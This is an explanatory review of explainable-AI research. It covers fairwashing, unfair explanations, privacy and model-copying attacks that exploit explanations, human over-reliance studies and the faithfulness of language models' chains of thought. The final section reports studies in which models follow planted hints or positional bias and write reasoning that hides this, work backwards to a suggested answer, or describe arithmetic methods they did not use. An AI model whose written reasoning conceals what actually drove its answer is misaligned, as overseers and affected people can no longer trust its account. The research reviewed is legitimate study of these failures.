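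Specifying an explanation method would not remove this freedom, because the bank would still choose the model. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could give quite different explanations for the same prediction. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another. An outsider would find it hard to prove that the bank had chosen its model for its explanations.

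An explanation can be useful even when a decision has no single true reason. A true counterfactual can help the applicant even if the bank chose it because it was harmless to the bank. However, she does not learn about the explanations the bank did not choose. The argument is therefore strongest when an explanation is meant to expose wrongdoing, and weaker when it is meant to help her qualify next time, because the bank also gains from customers who can repay.

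Bordt and colleagues point out that people have a reason to explain themselves honestly if they will deal with each other again, since false explanations eventually make others trust them less. An applicant whom the bank refuses once may never discover that its explanation was misleading, but a regulator who examines the bank every year is more likely to.

Bordt and colleagues recommend that outside examiners test the model directly. An examiner who can submit cases to it could compare approval rates across groups without reading any of the bank's explanations. With the source code and training data, she could also retrain the model or produce her own explanations. Some of her tests might closely resemble XAI methods, but Bordt and colleagues care that she, rather than the bank, designs and runs them. They therefore object mainly to letting an interested party provide the explanation, and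 investigators could still use XAI as a tool.

This kind of access requires examiners with time and expertise, and the bank has to open a confidential system and possibly its customers' records to them. Bordt and colleagues also say that more research is needed on what examiners can establish just by querying a model. Even a thorough audit would mainly protect applicants as a group, and the woman the bank refused would still need to know why. If society is unwilling to leave the bank any discretion, Bordt and colleagues see no solution except to prohibit opaque models in favour of interpretable or otherwise constrained ones. However, in 2022 they knew of no research on how interpretable models perform when interests conflict.

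### Do explanations reveal unfairness?

Many researchers nevertheless recommend XAI as a way to make AI fairer. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 175 articles and identified seven recurring claims. The broadest is that XAI helps to achieve fairness of an unspecified kind. Three others are that it helps people measure unfairness, find its sources and reduce it. Two more are that it informs people's judgements about fairness and lets them build their own ideas of fairness into a model. The last is that explanations make people see a system as fairer.

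Deck and colleagues found that many of these claims were vague, lacked any supporting moral argument or went beyond what the methods can do. Neither a low nor a high attribution for race or sex proves whether a model is fair. A common mistake is to treat a low attribution as proof of fairness, even though the model may be using a substitute such as neighbourhood.

Suppose two groups of students are equally likely to succeed at university, but the poorer group scores 50 points lower on the entrance test because its members cannot afford to retake it. A model that ignores group membership admits fewer of the poorer students, and group membership receives an attribution of zero. A model that adds 50 points to their scores admits both groups at the same rate, and group membership receives a large attribution. An auditor who looked only at attributions would prefer the model that disadvantages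 the poorer students. For the same reason, Deck and colleagues warn that removing a sensitive feature to make a model fairer can make it less fair. People still have to decide whether it is right to use group membership in this way, because attributions cannot show that.

The claim about perceptions is questionable for a different reason, which is that an explanation harms people if it makes them see an unfair system as fair. Deck and colleagues say a better aim is for people to see a system as fair only when it is. Companies may not share that aim. The survey cites an experimental study by John-Mathews, which showed that providers have an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to reveal an unfair incident, because it attracts less negative feedback.

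Explanations can still reveal unfairness when the people who produce them have no reason to hide it, as with the law-school counterfactuals. But finding no sign of unfairness does not show that a model is fair.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that fairwashing is a structural risk of all post-hoc explanation, not just something a few dishonest companies might do. A method with access only to a model's inputs and outputs can only test the model on particular cases. A fair and an unfair model could give the same outputs for all those cases and still treat real applicants differently. The method would then produce the same explanation for both. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair, however much researchers improve them.

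The conclusion about certification is right, but the argument supports less than it may seem to. Popoola and Sheppard only sketch the proof, which covers methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, so it does not apply to an auditor who inspects the weights. The proof shows that a deceptive model could exist, but gives no reason to think that a particular bank has one. It also depends on the test cases differing from the real ones. An auditor could test the model on past applicants and compare its outputs with the decisions the bank sent them. If the model treated those applicants fairly only during the audit, its outputs would not match the bank's records.

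Testing a model's decisions directly has the same weakness, because a model that behaves differently on artificial cases could pass those tests too. Auditors therefore also need access to records of real decisions. These records contain personal data and may not include race, which the auditors would then have to obtain or estimate.

### When some groups get worse explanations

Explanations can also be unfair themselves. Popoola and Sheppard give the example of two loan applicants who differ only in the group they belong to. The bank approves both, so their outcomes are equal, but the explanations count debt more heavily against one and income more generously for the other. By their definition, explanations are fair if, among people who are alike in every relevant respect, group membership makes no difference to the explanations they receive. In symbols,

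$$P(E \mid x_{\text{rel}}, A = a) = P(E \mid x_{\text{rel}}, A = b)$$

where $E$ is the explanation, $x_{\text{rel}}$ stands for the relevant features, and $a$ and $b$ are any two groups.

This definition needs care, because if the model weighs debt differently for the two groups, a faithful explanation should show it. Making the explanations equal without changing the model would be a form of fairwashing. The bank should correct the model instead.

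The case is clearer when explanations are less accurate for one group. Popoola and Sheppard note that minority groups often have few examples in the training data, which makes simple local imitations such as LIME's less reliable for them. Suppose LIME's imitation agrees with the model for 97% of 900 majority applicants but only 77% of 100 minority applicants. The average of 95% looks high, but 23 of the 100 minority applicants would receive an explanation of a decision the model did not make, compared with 27 of the 900 others. Reporting accuracy separately for each group would reveal this difference, but the bank would need to know which group each applicant belongs to, and estimates for small groups would be imprecise.

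Even an accurate explanation may be less useful to some people than to others. Advice to earn $15,000 more is harder to follow for someone who faces discrimination at work. Goethals and colleagues describe how a company could create such differences deliberately, by giving easy advice to the customers it wants and nearly impossible advice to the others. The company would then be discriminating through its explanations even if the model were perfectly fair. Auditors can compare how hard the advice is to follow across groups. But Popoola and Sheppard say that no existing measure captures whether different groups are equally able to understand an explanation and act on it, which would have to be tested in studies with people.

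### What explanations reveal about other people

People who receive an explanation may misuse it, for example in a membership inference attack, in which they try to discover whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained the model on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that explanations can make it easier to tell whether a record was in a model's training data. Training tends to push the boundary between the model's possible decisions away from the training records. For an input close to that boundary, a gradient explanation often varies more from one feature to another. A less varied explanation is therefore a clue that the record was in the training data. The strength of the clue depends on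 the data, and it disappeared in experiments on artificial data with few features.

Explanations that cite past cases pose a far greater risk to privacy. A bank might explain a refusal by showing the applicant the earlier customers' records that most influenced it, which discloses those records directly. Shokri and colleagues showed that an attacker who repeatedly requested such explanations could recover almost the whole training set when the data had many features. Minorities were at particular risk because unusual records tend to have more influence on the model.

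Judging the danger of an explanation requires comparing the same attacker with and without it. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) found that many of the studies do not make this comparison cleanly. For instance, one very successful attack combined explanations with a new way of querying the model, and much of the improvement remained without the explanations.

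The results also vary widely. On one set of credit data, an attack based on counterfactuals identified 5.13% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of those outside it. Random guessing with the same error rate would have identified 1%. In several tests on income and diabetes data, the same kind of attack did little better than chance.

An explanation can also expose the person it describes. Suppose a bank's model lowers the estimated risk by 0.01 for every £1,000 of income, and the average income is £40,000. If an applicant's SHAP chart shows "income: +0.10", she earns £30,000. Anyone who knows these figures can work this out from the chart, even if it doesn't state her income. Real models are usually more complicated, but Oksuz and colleagues describe a study in which researchers estimated people's private data from their Shapley values on services from Google, Microsoft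 and IBM. The bank should therefore protect the chart as carefully as the application.

Interpretable models do not solve the privacy problem. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a study in which membership inference attacks succeeded more often against decision trees and simple imitations of opaque models than against the opaque models themselves.

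The best-known protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise, calibrated so that no single person's record can change the results by much. The noise also makes explanations less exact, and an applicant who acts on a distorted one may waste her effort. Shokri and colleagues found a similar trade-off in methods without noise added for privacy. SmoothGrad and related methods leaked less information but relied on unfamiliar inputs, which can make an explanation less faithful.

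Protecting explanations against leakage may sometimes make them only slightly less useful. In *DeepLeak* (2026), Oksuz and colleagues tested protections for 15 explanation methods on image models. They reported that the protections reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their measured usefulness on average. But a small average loss could hide a serious error in one person's explanation, and it is uncertain whether the 3.3% figure would hold for credit data.

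### Copying the model

Explanations also help outsiders copy a model. If a model is a weighted sum, a single gradient explanation reveals all its weights. Oksuz and colleagues report that an attacker needed only 10 gradient explanations to build a 95% accurate copy of a network that reads handwritten digits, while an attacker who saw only the predicted digits needed 1,000 queries. Another attack used counterfactuals from 1,000 queries to copy a model of income, and the copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time. Counterfactuals help an attacker because they show where a decision changes. Giving applicants several different counterfactuals protects them from a bank that chooses explanations selectively, but it also makes the bank's model easier to copy.

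Such attacks can take many queries and do not always succeed. One attack on an image model needed 2.5 million queries, and LIME and SHAP explanations of individual pixels were too uninformative to help.

A company can try to stop attackers from copying its model by limiting the number of explanations each user receives, but some attacks need so few that a limit strict enough to stop them would also obstruct honest users. In one study, adding simple noise to the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Withholding explanations does not end the risk, because an attacker can compute rough ones from the model's predictions.

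Copying mainly harms the company, although an attacker can use a copy to prepare attacks on people's privacy. Copying can also serve the public. ProPublica had to study COMPAS from outside because the formula was secret, and a more accurate copy might have helped it avoid the mistake that Rudin identified. A bank that blocks every attempt to reconstruct its model also blocks investigators without official access.

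### Gaming the decision

Applicants who know which feature raises their score may change it without becoming more likely to repay. Suppose that 5% of people with one credit card default, compared with 15% of people with three, and that a bank lends only to people with one. The bank has 100 borrowers when it explains this rule to 100 applicants with three cards, who each close two and apply again. If the number of cards was only a sign of their financial habits, 15 of them will still default. The bank now lends to 200 people, and its default rate has doubled from 5% to 10%.

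The explanation was accurate, and the applicants did nothing dishonest. They did what advocates of recourse want people to be able to do. But if the bank responds by tightening its criteria, it may start refusing people who would have repaid, including some who never had more than one card.

Some features are easier to manipulate than others. An applicant can easily change the stated purpose of a loan, but a five-year payment record is hard to fake. The bank could verify more of what applicants report, but this would make applications slower and more expensive. It could also give vaguer explanations, but honest applicants would lose useful advice, and people who could afford a consultant might learn the criteria anyway.

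A more lasting remedy is to base the score on facts that affect repayment, such as the size of the monthly instalment relative to income. An applicant who responds by asking for a smaller loan becomes a safer borrower, so the bank has no reason to hide the rule. For such a score, the bank must find out what causes people to default, which its past records alone may not show. It may also have to give up features that predict default well only while applicants do not know about them.

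## Do explanations help people judge when to rely on AI?

A loan officer must decide for each application whether to follow a model's recommendation, and can decide wrongly even after reading an accurate explanation from an honest source. In many experiments, explanations have made people more willing to accept a model's output whether or not it was correct. Supporters of XAI hope that explanations will instead help people follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

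### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's output when it is right and correcting it when it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, distinguish it from over-reliance, which means accepting an output that is wrong, and under-reliance, which means rejecting one that is right.

Suppose an officer reviews 100 loan applications using a model that judges 80 of them correctly. The table compares what the officer does with and without explanations.

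| | Model is right (80 cases) | Model is wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer accepts | Appropriate reliance: 64 without explanations, 70 with them | Over-reliance: 8 without, 14 with |
| Officer rejects | Under-reliance: 16 without, 10 with | Appropriate rejection: 12 without, 6 with |

Without explanations, the officer accepts 72 recommendations and makes 64 + 12 = 76 correct decisions. With explanations, the officer accepts 84 recommendations but still makes 70 + 6 = 76 correct decisions.

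Accuracy can also rise for the wrong reason. An officer who accepted every recommendation without reading it would be right 80 times, but would over-rely on the model in all 20 cases where it was wrong. When a model is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them defer to it, even a false explanation, will improve their accuracy.

People who accept an AI's answer may not have relied on it, because they might have reached the same answer alone. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 of them asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Researchers can then count how often people with a wrong first answer switch to the AI's right one, and how often people with a right first answer keep it when the AI is wrong.

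### Noticing a model's mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice when it goes wrong. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up either two or eight weighted features. Some saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price.

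The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. Those who saw the two-feature formula best predicted the model's output, but this did not help them recognise a bad prediction.

The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes no worse than those who didn't. In the fourth, seeing the weights also had no clear disadvantage when participants were warned that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

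These experiments used an interpretable model, so inaccurate explanations cannot have caused the result. Even the kind of model Rudin recommends may not help a user catch errors in individual cases. It can still help the people who build and test it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the formula where the model would fail and used this to design the three-bathroom apartment.

Earlier studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people using it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI's help about 75%, and the AI alone 87%. Such an improvement could come entirely from people deferring to the AI more often.

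They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, and recruited 1,626 people online. The participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). For beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. When the words that LIME identified as important were also highlighted, accuracy was 88%, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

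None of the explanations was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence, even when an expert had written them. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, such explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could solve those cases alone, and the participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI make obvious mistakes taught participants to rely on it less.

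A loan officer has fewer chances to learn this way, because the bank cannot see which of the people it refused would have repaid.

Technical experience may not prevent over-reliance either. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations misled data scientists into trusting models too much when considering them for deployment. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues raised the same concern in a 2020 study of how data scientists use explanation tools. Such mistakes are especially worrying because developers are the readers best equipped to use technical explanations. There is less evidence about professionals such as doctors and loan officers, because 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used novices.

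### Getting people to check

People may accept bad advice because they do not examine each explanation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest that users instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, and may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. They tested cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think when they make a decision.

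In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Those in the cognitive forcing groups saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button to request it. The table gives the share of meals for which people identified the right ingredient.

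| Condition | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those with no AI. Across all meals, it did not significantly improve people's choices. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that forcing people to think also made them less likely to follow the AI when it was right. When the AI was wrong, participants tended to do better with designs they liked and trusted less, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction might choose one that encouraged over-reliance.

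The experiment had no group that received suggestions without explanations, so it cannot show how much of the harm came from the explanations. The explanations were also poorly suited to revealing the AI's mistakes. They gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each replacement, but the AI's errors came from failing to recognise an ingredient in the photograph. Someone could check every number and still miss the mistake unless they noticed that, for example, the rice was missing from the AI's list of ingredients.

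Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to make checking easier instead. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, so they have little reason to check an explanation if that takes as much work as doing the task. In their experiments, a total of 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI was right 80% of the time, and its explanation was a highlighted route to the exit it had chosen. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

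In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which were 50 by 50 squares. At that size, checking whether a highlighted line crosses a wall is much quicker than solving the maze. In later studies, people over-relied less when explanations were easier to check, such as a highlighted route instead of a written list of turns, and when they earned more for correct answers.

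The highlighted route works so well because people can use it to check the answer. If it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right, regardless of how the AI found it. A loan officer can't check a prediction this way with a chart of Shapley values, because even a chart that describes the model perfectly does not show whether the applicant will repay. The chart can expose an error only if the officer knows something relevant, such as that the applicant made a payment the chart counts as missed. The graduate students who saw highlighted snow in the wolf photographs also had relevant knowledge, that snow does not make an animal a wolf.

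The difference between the maze and the loan may help explain why results vary so much. Raees and Papangelis report that cognitive forcing and second opinions improved appropriate reliance in some studies, while explanations based on features or similar examples had no effect. Their review does not pool the results into one estimate, and the studies differ in tasks and measures, so it cannot show how large these effects are.

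### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write explanations that read like an expert's argument, but whether this helps seems to depend on whether readers can check the argument. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a pattern. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either an explanation written by a language model or a heatmap of the image. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, but was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

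A separate experiment used law school questions like those in Bansal and colleagues' study. The AI answered 60% of the questions correctly, and each of the four groups had 20 people.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
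| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people both accept right answers and correct wrong ones, so greater trust alone does not explain the improvement. The participants were also more accurate than the AI alone. The explanations probably helped because a reader can check a written argument against the text of the question, whereas a verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to verify. However, the groups were small, and even with the best explanations people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

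Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied a case where checking is much harder. They gave high school graduates questions from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants, in five groups of 25, judged whether each answer was correct. The rates for wrong answers in this table can be calculated from the study's other results.

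| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Chain of thought | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. People who saw an argument for the answer accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the answer alone, but their acceptance of right answers rose by more, and their judgements were slightly more accurate overall. The paper measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. The groups were so small that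 differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Showing people arguments on both sides looks more promising. It lowered false trust to 40.9%, and people who read the arguments accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones than people who saw only the answer. Bansal and colleagues had tried a similar approach, highlighting evidence for the AI's two most likely answers. This made people less likely to follow the AI's mistakes in a pilot study, but in the main experiment it did not make them significantly more accurate than showing them the AI's confidence did.

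Another approach is to provide evidence from outside the model. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers from a language model, while sources they could verify reduced their reliance on wrong ones. Like the highlighted route through the maze, a source lets readers test an answer without knowing how the model works, but only if they open it and can understand it.

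Letting users question the system in conversation does not necessarily solve the problem either. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who used explanation interfaces understood the system better and trusted it more, but also over-relied on it more.

### Trust in wrong answers

A persuasive explanation can also make it hard to tell a wrong answer from a right one, whether or not anyone intends it to. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people to rate their trust in an AI's answers from 1 to 7. Each person saw 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, all with explanations, and said what they mainly based each rating on.

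People said they had relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. Their average trust in those cases was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, not a significant difference. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. People could often tell that something was wrong when they used their own knowledge, but generally could not when they depended on the explanation.

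Across all ratings, people trusted right answers more than wrong ones. The difference was large for easy questions (an average of 4.98 for right answers and 3.69 for wrong ones), but it reversed slightly for the hardest questions. It also reversed for questions about biology, medicine and health, where wrong answers averaged 5.10 and right ones 4.76. Explanations may therefore be least useful for warning people about wrong answers when they most need the warning.

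The study measured self-reported trust, so it does not show how many people would have acted on a wrong answer. It also had no group that saw wrong answers without explanations, so the ratings cannot show how much trust, if any, the explanations added.

The experiments also showed people far more wrong answers than they would see from most working systems. Three-quarters of the answers in this study were wrong, as were half of those in the study by Palod and colleagues. People who use a model that is right 98% of the time will see fewer mistakes, but they may also stop looking for them.

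### Harm without deception

In 2021 Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl introduced the term "explainability pitfalls" for harms that explanations cause without anyone intending to manipulate the user. They contrasted these with dark patterns, which are designed to trick people. The apartment experiments illustrate a pitfall. The formula was true and the people who displayed it hid nothing, yet it made participants less likely to correct a bad prediction.

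Martens and colleagues describe a similar danger, an illusion of understanding, in which people believe they understand how a model works when they still can't understand it. A loan officer with this illusion may stop asking questions that an officer given no explanation would ask.

Good intentions affect how much blame a bank deserves, but they do not make a wrongful refusal less harmful to the applicant. They also become a weaker excuse as evidence accumulates, and researchers have documented for years the risk of giving officers explanations without checking whether the officers still catch the model's mistakes.

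Martens and colleagues compare their warnings to *caveat emptor*, the principle that buyers are responsible for checking the quality of what they buy. The comparison fits a bank that buys an explanation tool, since it can test the tool before using it, but not the applicant, who did not choose the tool and may never see the explanation that misled the officer.

The officer may also have little reason to be careful. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people over-relied less on AI when a correct answer earned them more money. If the same is true at work, people will check less when someone else suffers for their mistakes. An officer loses nothing by refusing a creditworthy applicant, but could be embarrassed if they approve a loan against the model's advice and the borrower defaults. The bank could change these incentives by having a second person review a sample of refusals and by not penalising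 officers for well-reasoned disagreements with the model.

Greater reliance can also move mistakes from some applicants to others. In the example of 100 applications, the officer made 24 mistakes both with and without explanations. But with them, mistakes fell from 16 to 10 in cases the model got right and rose from 8 to 14 in cases it got wrong. If the model is wrong mostly about people with unusual records, such as recent immigrants with short credit histories, those applicants would be worse off, though the bank would see no change in its overall accuracy.

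People who ask a language model about their own health or money bear the consequences of its mistakes themselves, and some are more exposed than others. Fan and colleagues found that people with a bachelor's degree rated wrong answers 0.56 points lower than right ones, compared with 0.19 points for people with less formal education. The difference was 0.14 points among people aged 18 to 24 and 1.07 among the small group aged 65 and over.

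Remedies can also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues compared people who enjoy demanding mental work with people who enjoy it less. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the first group's rate of fully correct meal choices from 2% to 11%. The second group's rate went from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant improvement. If a hospital relied on cognitive forcing, it might protect patients better when their doctor enjoys demanding mental work.

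## Do the reasons a language model writes explain its answers?

A loan officer who wants to know why a language model recommended refusing an applicant can read the reasons it wrote. Many current models write step-by-step text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If someone asks for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm, a model may write that the third side is 13 cm, because 5² + 12² = 13², and then add the three sides to get 30 cm.

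Unlike an explanation from SHAP or LIME, a chain of thought comes from the model itself and may be part of how it reaches the answer. Language models produce text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. The "13" in the chain can therefore help produce the "30" in the answer. But most of the model's calculation never appears as text, and the model may have reached 30 in some other way.

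### Fluent and faithful explanations

People find explanations in ordinary language more plausible than highlighted words, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. A chart of attributions looks like technical output that needs interpreting, whereas anyone can follow a paragraph that moves from facts to a conclusion, and it reads as if a careful person wrote it.

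Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, measured how much the fluency and faithfulness of explanations can differ. They trained three models to play Crafter, a game about gathering resources and making tools, and gave each a different goal, such as finding diamonds. A dashboard presented the output of explanation tools as charts, while three systems based on language models explained the trained models' choices in words. To score faithfulness, an evaluator turned each explanation into predictions about what the trained model would do in altered situations, and the researchers ran that model to count how many were correct.

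The three language-model systems scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency but only 0.14 to 0.18 for faithfulness. The dashboard scored 0.26 for fluency and 0.20 for faithfulness. A language model rated the fluency, so the experiment does not show how much people would have trusted the explanations. But a reader could not have judged from the explanations' fluency whether they were true.

### Four requirements

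Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four requirements for a faithful chain.

- **Causal relevance:** each step must matter to the answer. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and the model still gives the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer must come from the written reasoning and not from something else. Suppose the triangle question includes a false statement that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. A model may copy that number and answer 32 cm without mentioning where it came from.
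- **Completeness:** the chain must disclose every factor that was critical to the answer.
- **Soundness:** the reasoning must meet the relevant standards, such as those of logic or law.

An explanation can be complete without recording every internal operation. Barez and colleagues accept Fleisher's argument that a simplified account can provide understanding if it describes the important causes correctly.

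Soundness fits less well with the other three requirements. Barez and colleagues include it even though they concede that a model may itself reason badly. If a model refuses an applicant because of her name and writes that this was the reason, its reasoning is indefensible but its explanation is faithful, and that explanation would give her strong grounds for a complaint. Soundness is a good standard for the model's reasoning, but the other three are better tests of whether the chain of thought describes that reasoning.

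Many researchers assume that chains of thought are faithful. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mentioned chain of thought, and used the language model GPT-4o to classify what each claimed about interpretability. In 18.6% of them, the main method treated the chain as an account of the model's internal computation, for instance by reading it to diagnose errors. Another 3.1% relied on chains to argue that a system was safe or ready to use. The central claims of these two groups, 21.7% of the papers in total, would fail if the chains were unfaithful. A further 15.2% presented chains to readers as explanations but did not base their methods on them.

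The share was higher in some fields where mistakes are dangerous, at 14 of 35 medical papers and 14 of 37 papers on autonomous robots. It was 3 of 13 in law and finance. The percentages are rough because the numbers are small and GPT-4o judged excerpts instead of whole papers.

### The hint test

Researchers can test a chain of thought by planting a known influence on the answer. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint such as "the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

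In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues used a subtler hint, arranging the example multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on one set of tasks. Their chains of thought gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the ordering.

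Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models trained specifically to reason in writing. According to Barez and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so about 39% of the time. In another test, R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked that training. This training may therefore make a model's written reasoning more informative, but R1's two scores show how much the result depends on the hints.

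Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a trigonometry problem, suggested that the answer was 4, and examined the model's internal activity as it responded. The model wrote out a calculation that arrived at 4, including a step in which a cosine came to 0.8. They found that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

They also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the model retrieved a rough result for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and other parts contributed to the exact sum. When they asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. This example is weaker evidence about chains of thought because the model gave its description afterwards, but it shows that a model can convincingly describe a standard method without having used it.

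Some failures are easier to detect than others. Barez and colleagues describe three kinds:

| Failure | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The model argues for an answer it chose for another reason | It follows a hint and writes a calculation to match | Add or remove the hint and compare the answers |
| The model corrects an error without mentioning it | It calculates a side of 16 cm, then uses the right value, 13 cm | Read the chain closely |
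| The model uses a shortcut it does not mention | It combines a remembered result with ordinary addition | Examine its internal activity |

An attentive loan officer might notice the second failure. The other two can leave a coherent text with nothing in it to arouse suspicion.

### Can a chain be faithful without mentioning the hint?

In 2026, Zaman and Srivastava disputed the conclusion that researchers had drawn from these hint results, which date from 2025 or earlier. They argued that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to try a method it would not otherwise have considered. If the model then writes out that method, and a different result in the calculation would have changed its answer, the written steps did produce the answer, and the chain leaves out only why the model tried that method.

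Barez and colleagues acknowledge the warning that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. Their four requirements help settle part of the dispute. In the kind of case Zaman and Srivastava describe, the chain of thought can meet two of them, causal relevance and causal dependence, but it still fails a third, completeness, if the model would have answered differently without the hint.

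A model's written reasoning can leave out something that changed its answer, and how much this matters depends on what the reader needs. Suppose a loan officer adds a note that an application "looks weak", and the model recommends refusing the loan, which it would not have done without the note. Its written reasoning covers only the applicant's debt and income. That reasoning may have contributed to the recommendation, but the applicant would most want to challenge the note, and she doesn't know it exists.

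A high score on the hint test would not prove that chains of thought are faithful either, because a model could mention every hint and still leave out other influences or include steps that had no effect on its answer.

Barez and colleagues defend this standard against the objection that it is too strict because people also give reasons that leave out what influenced them. They argue that, in critical fields, people's accounts can be checked against other evidence, such as official documents. They add that training can teach a model to keep its objectives out of its text, and that researchers can examine a model's internal activity in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's mind.

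### Why chains leave things out

A chain of thought presents one step after another, but a language model does many calculations at once. When asked for the square root of 144, it may retrieve the answer from memory, calculate it and match the question to a similar problem at the same time. In one experiment, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain, and the model still answered 12. The deleted step may have described one way the model really reached the answer, but the model had other ways to reach it.

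The benefit of a chain of reasoning also does not always come from its content. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which models solved some problems better after producing meaningless filler such as rows of dots, which gave them more opportunities to calculate. Other models learned about as well from corrupted reasoning steps as from correct ones.

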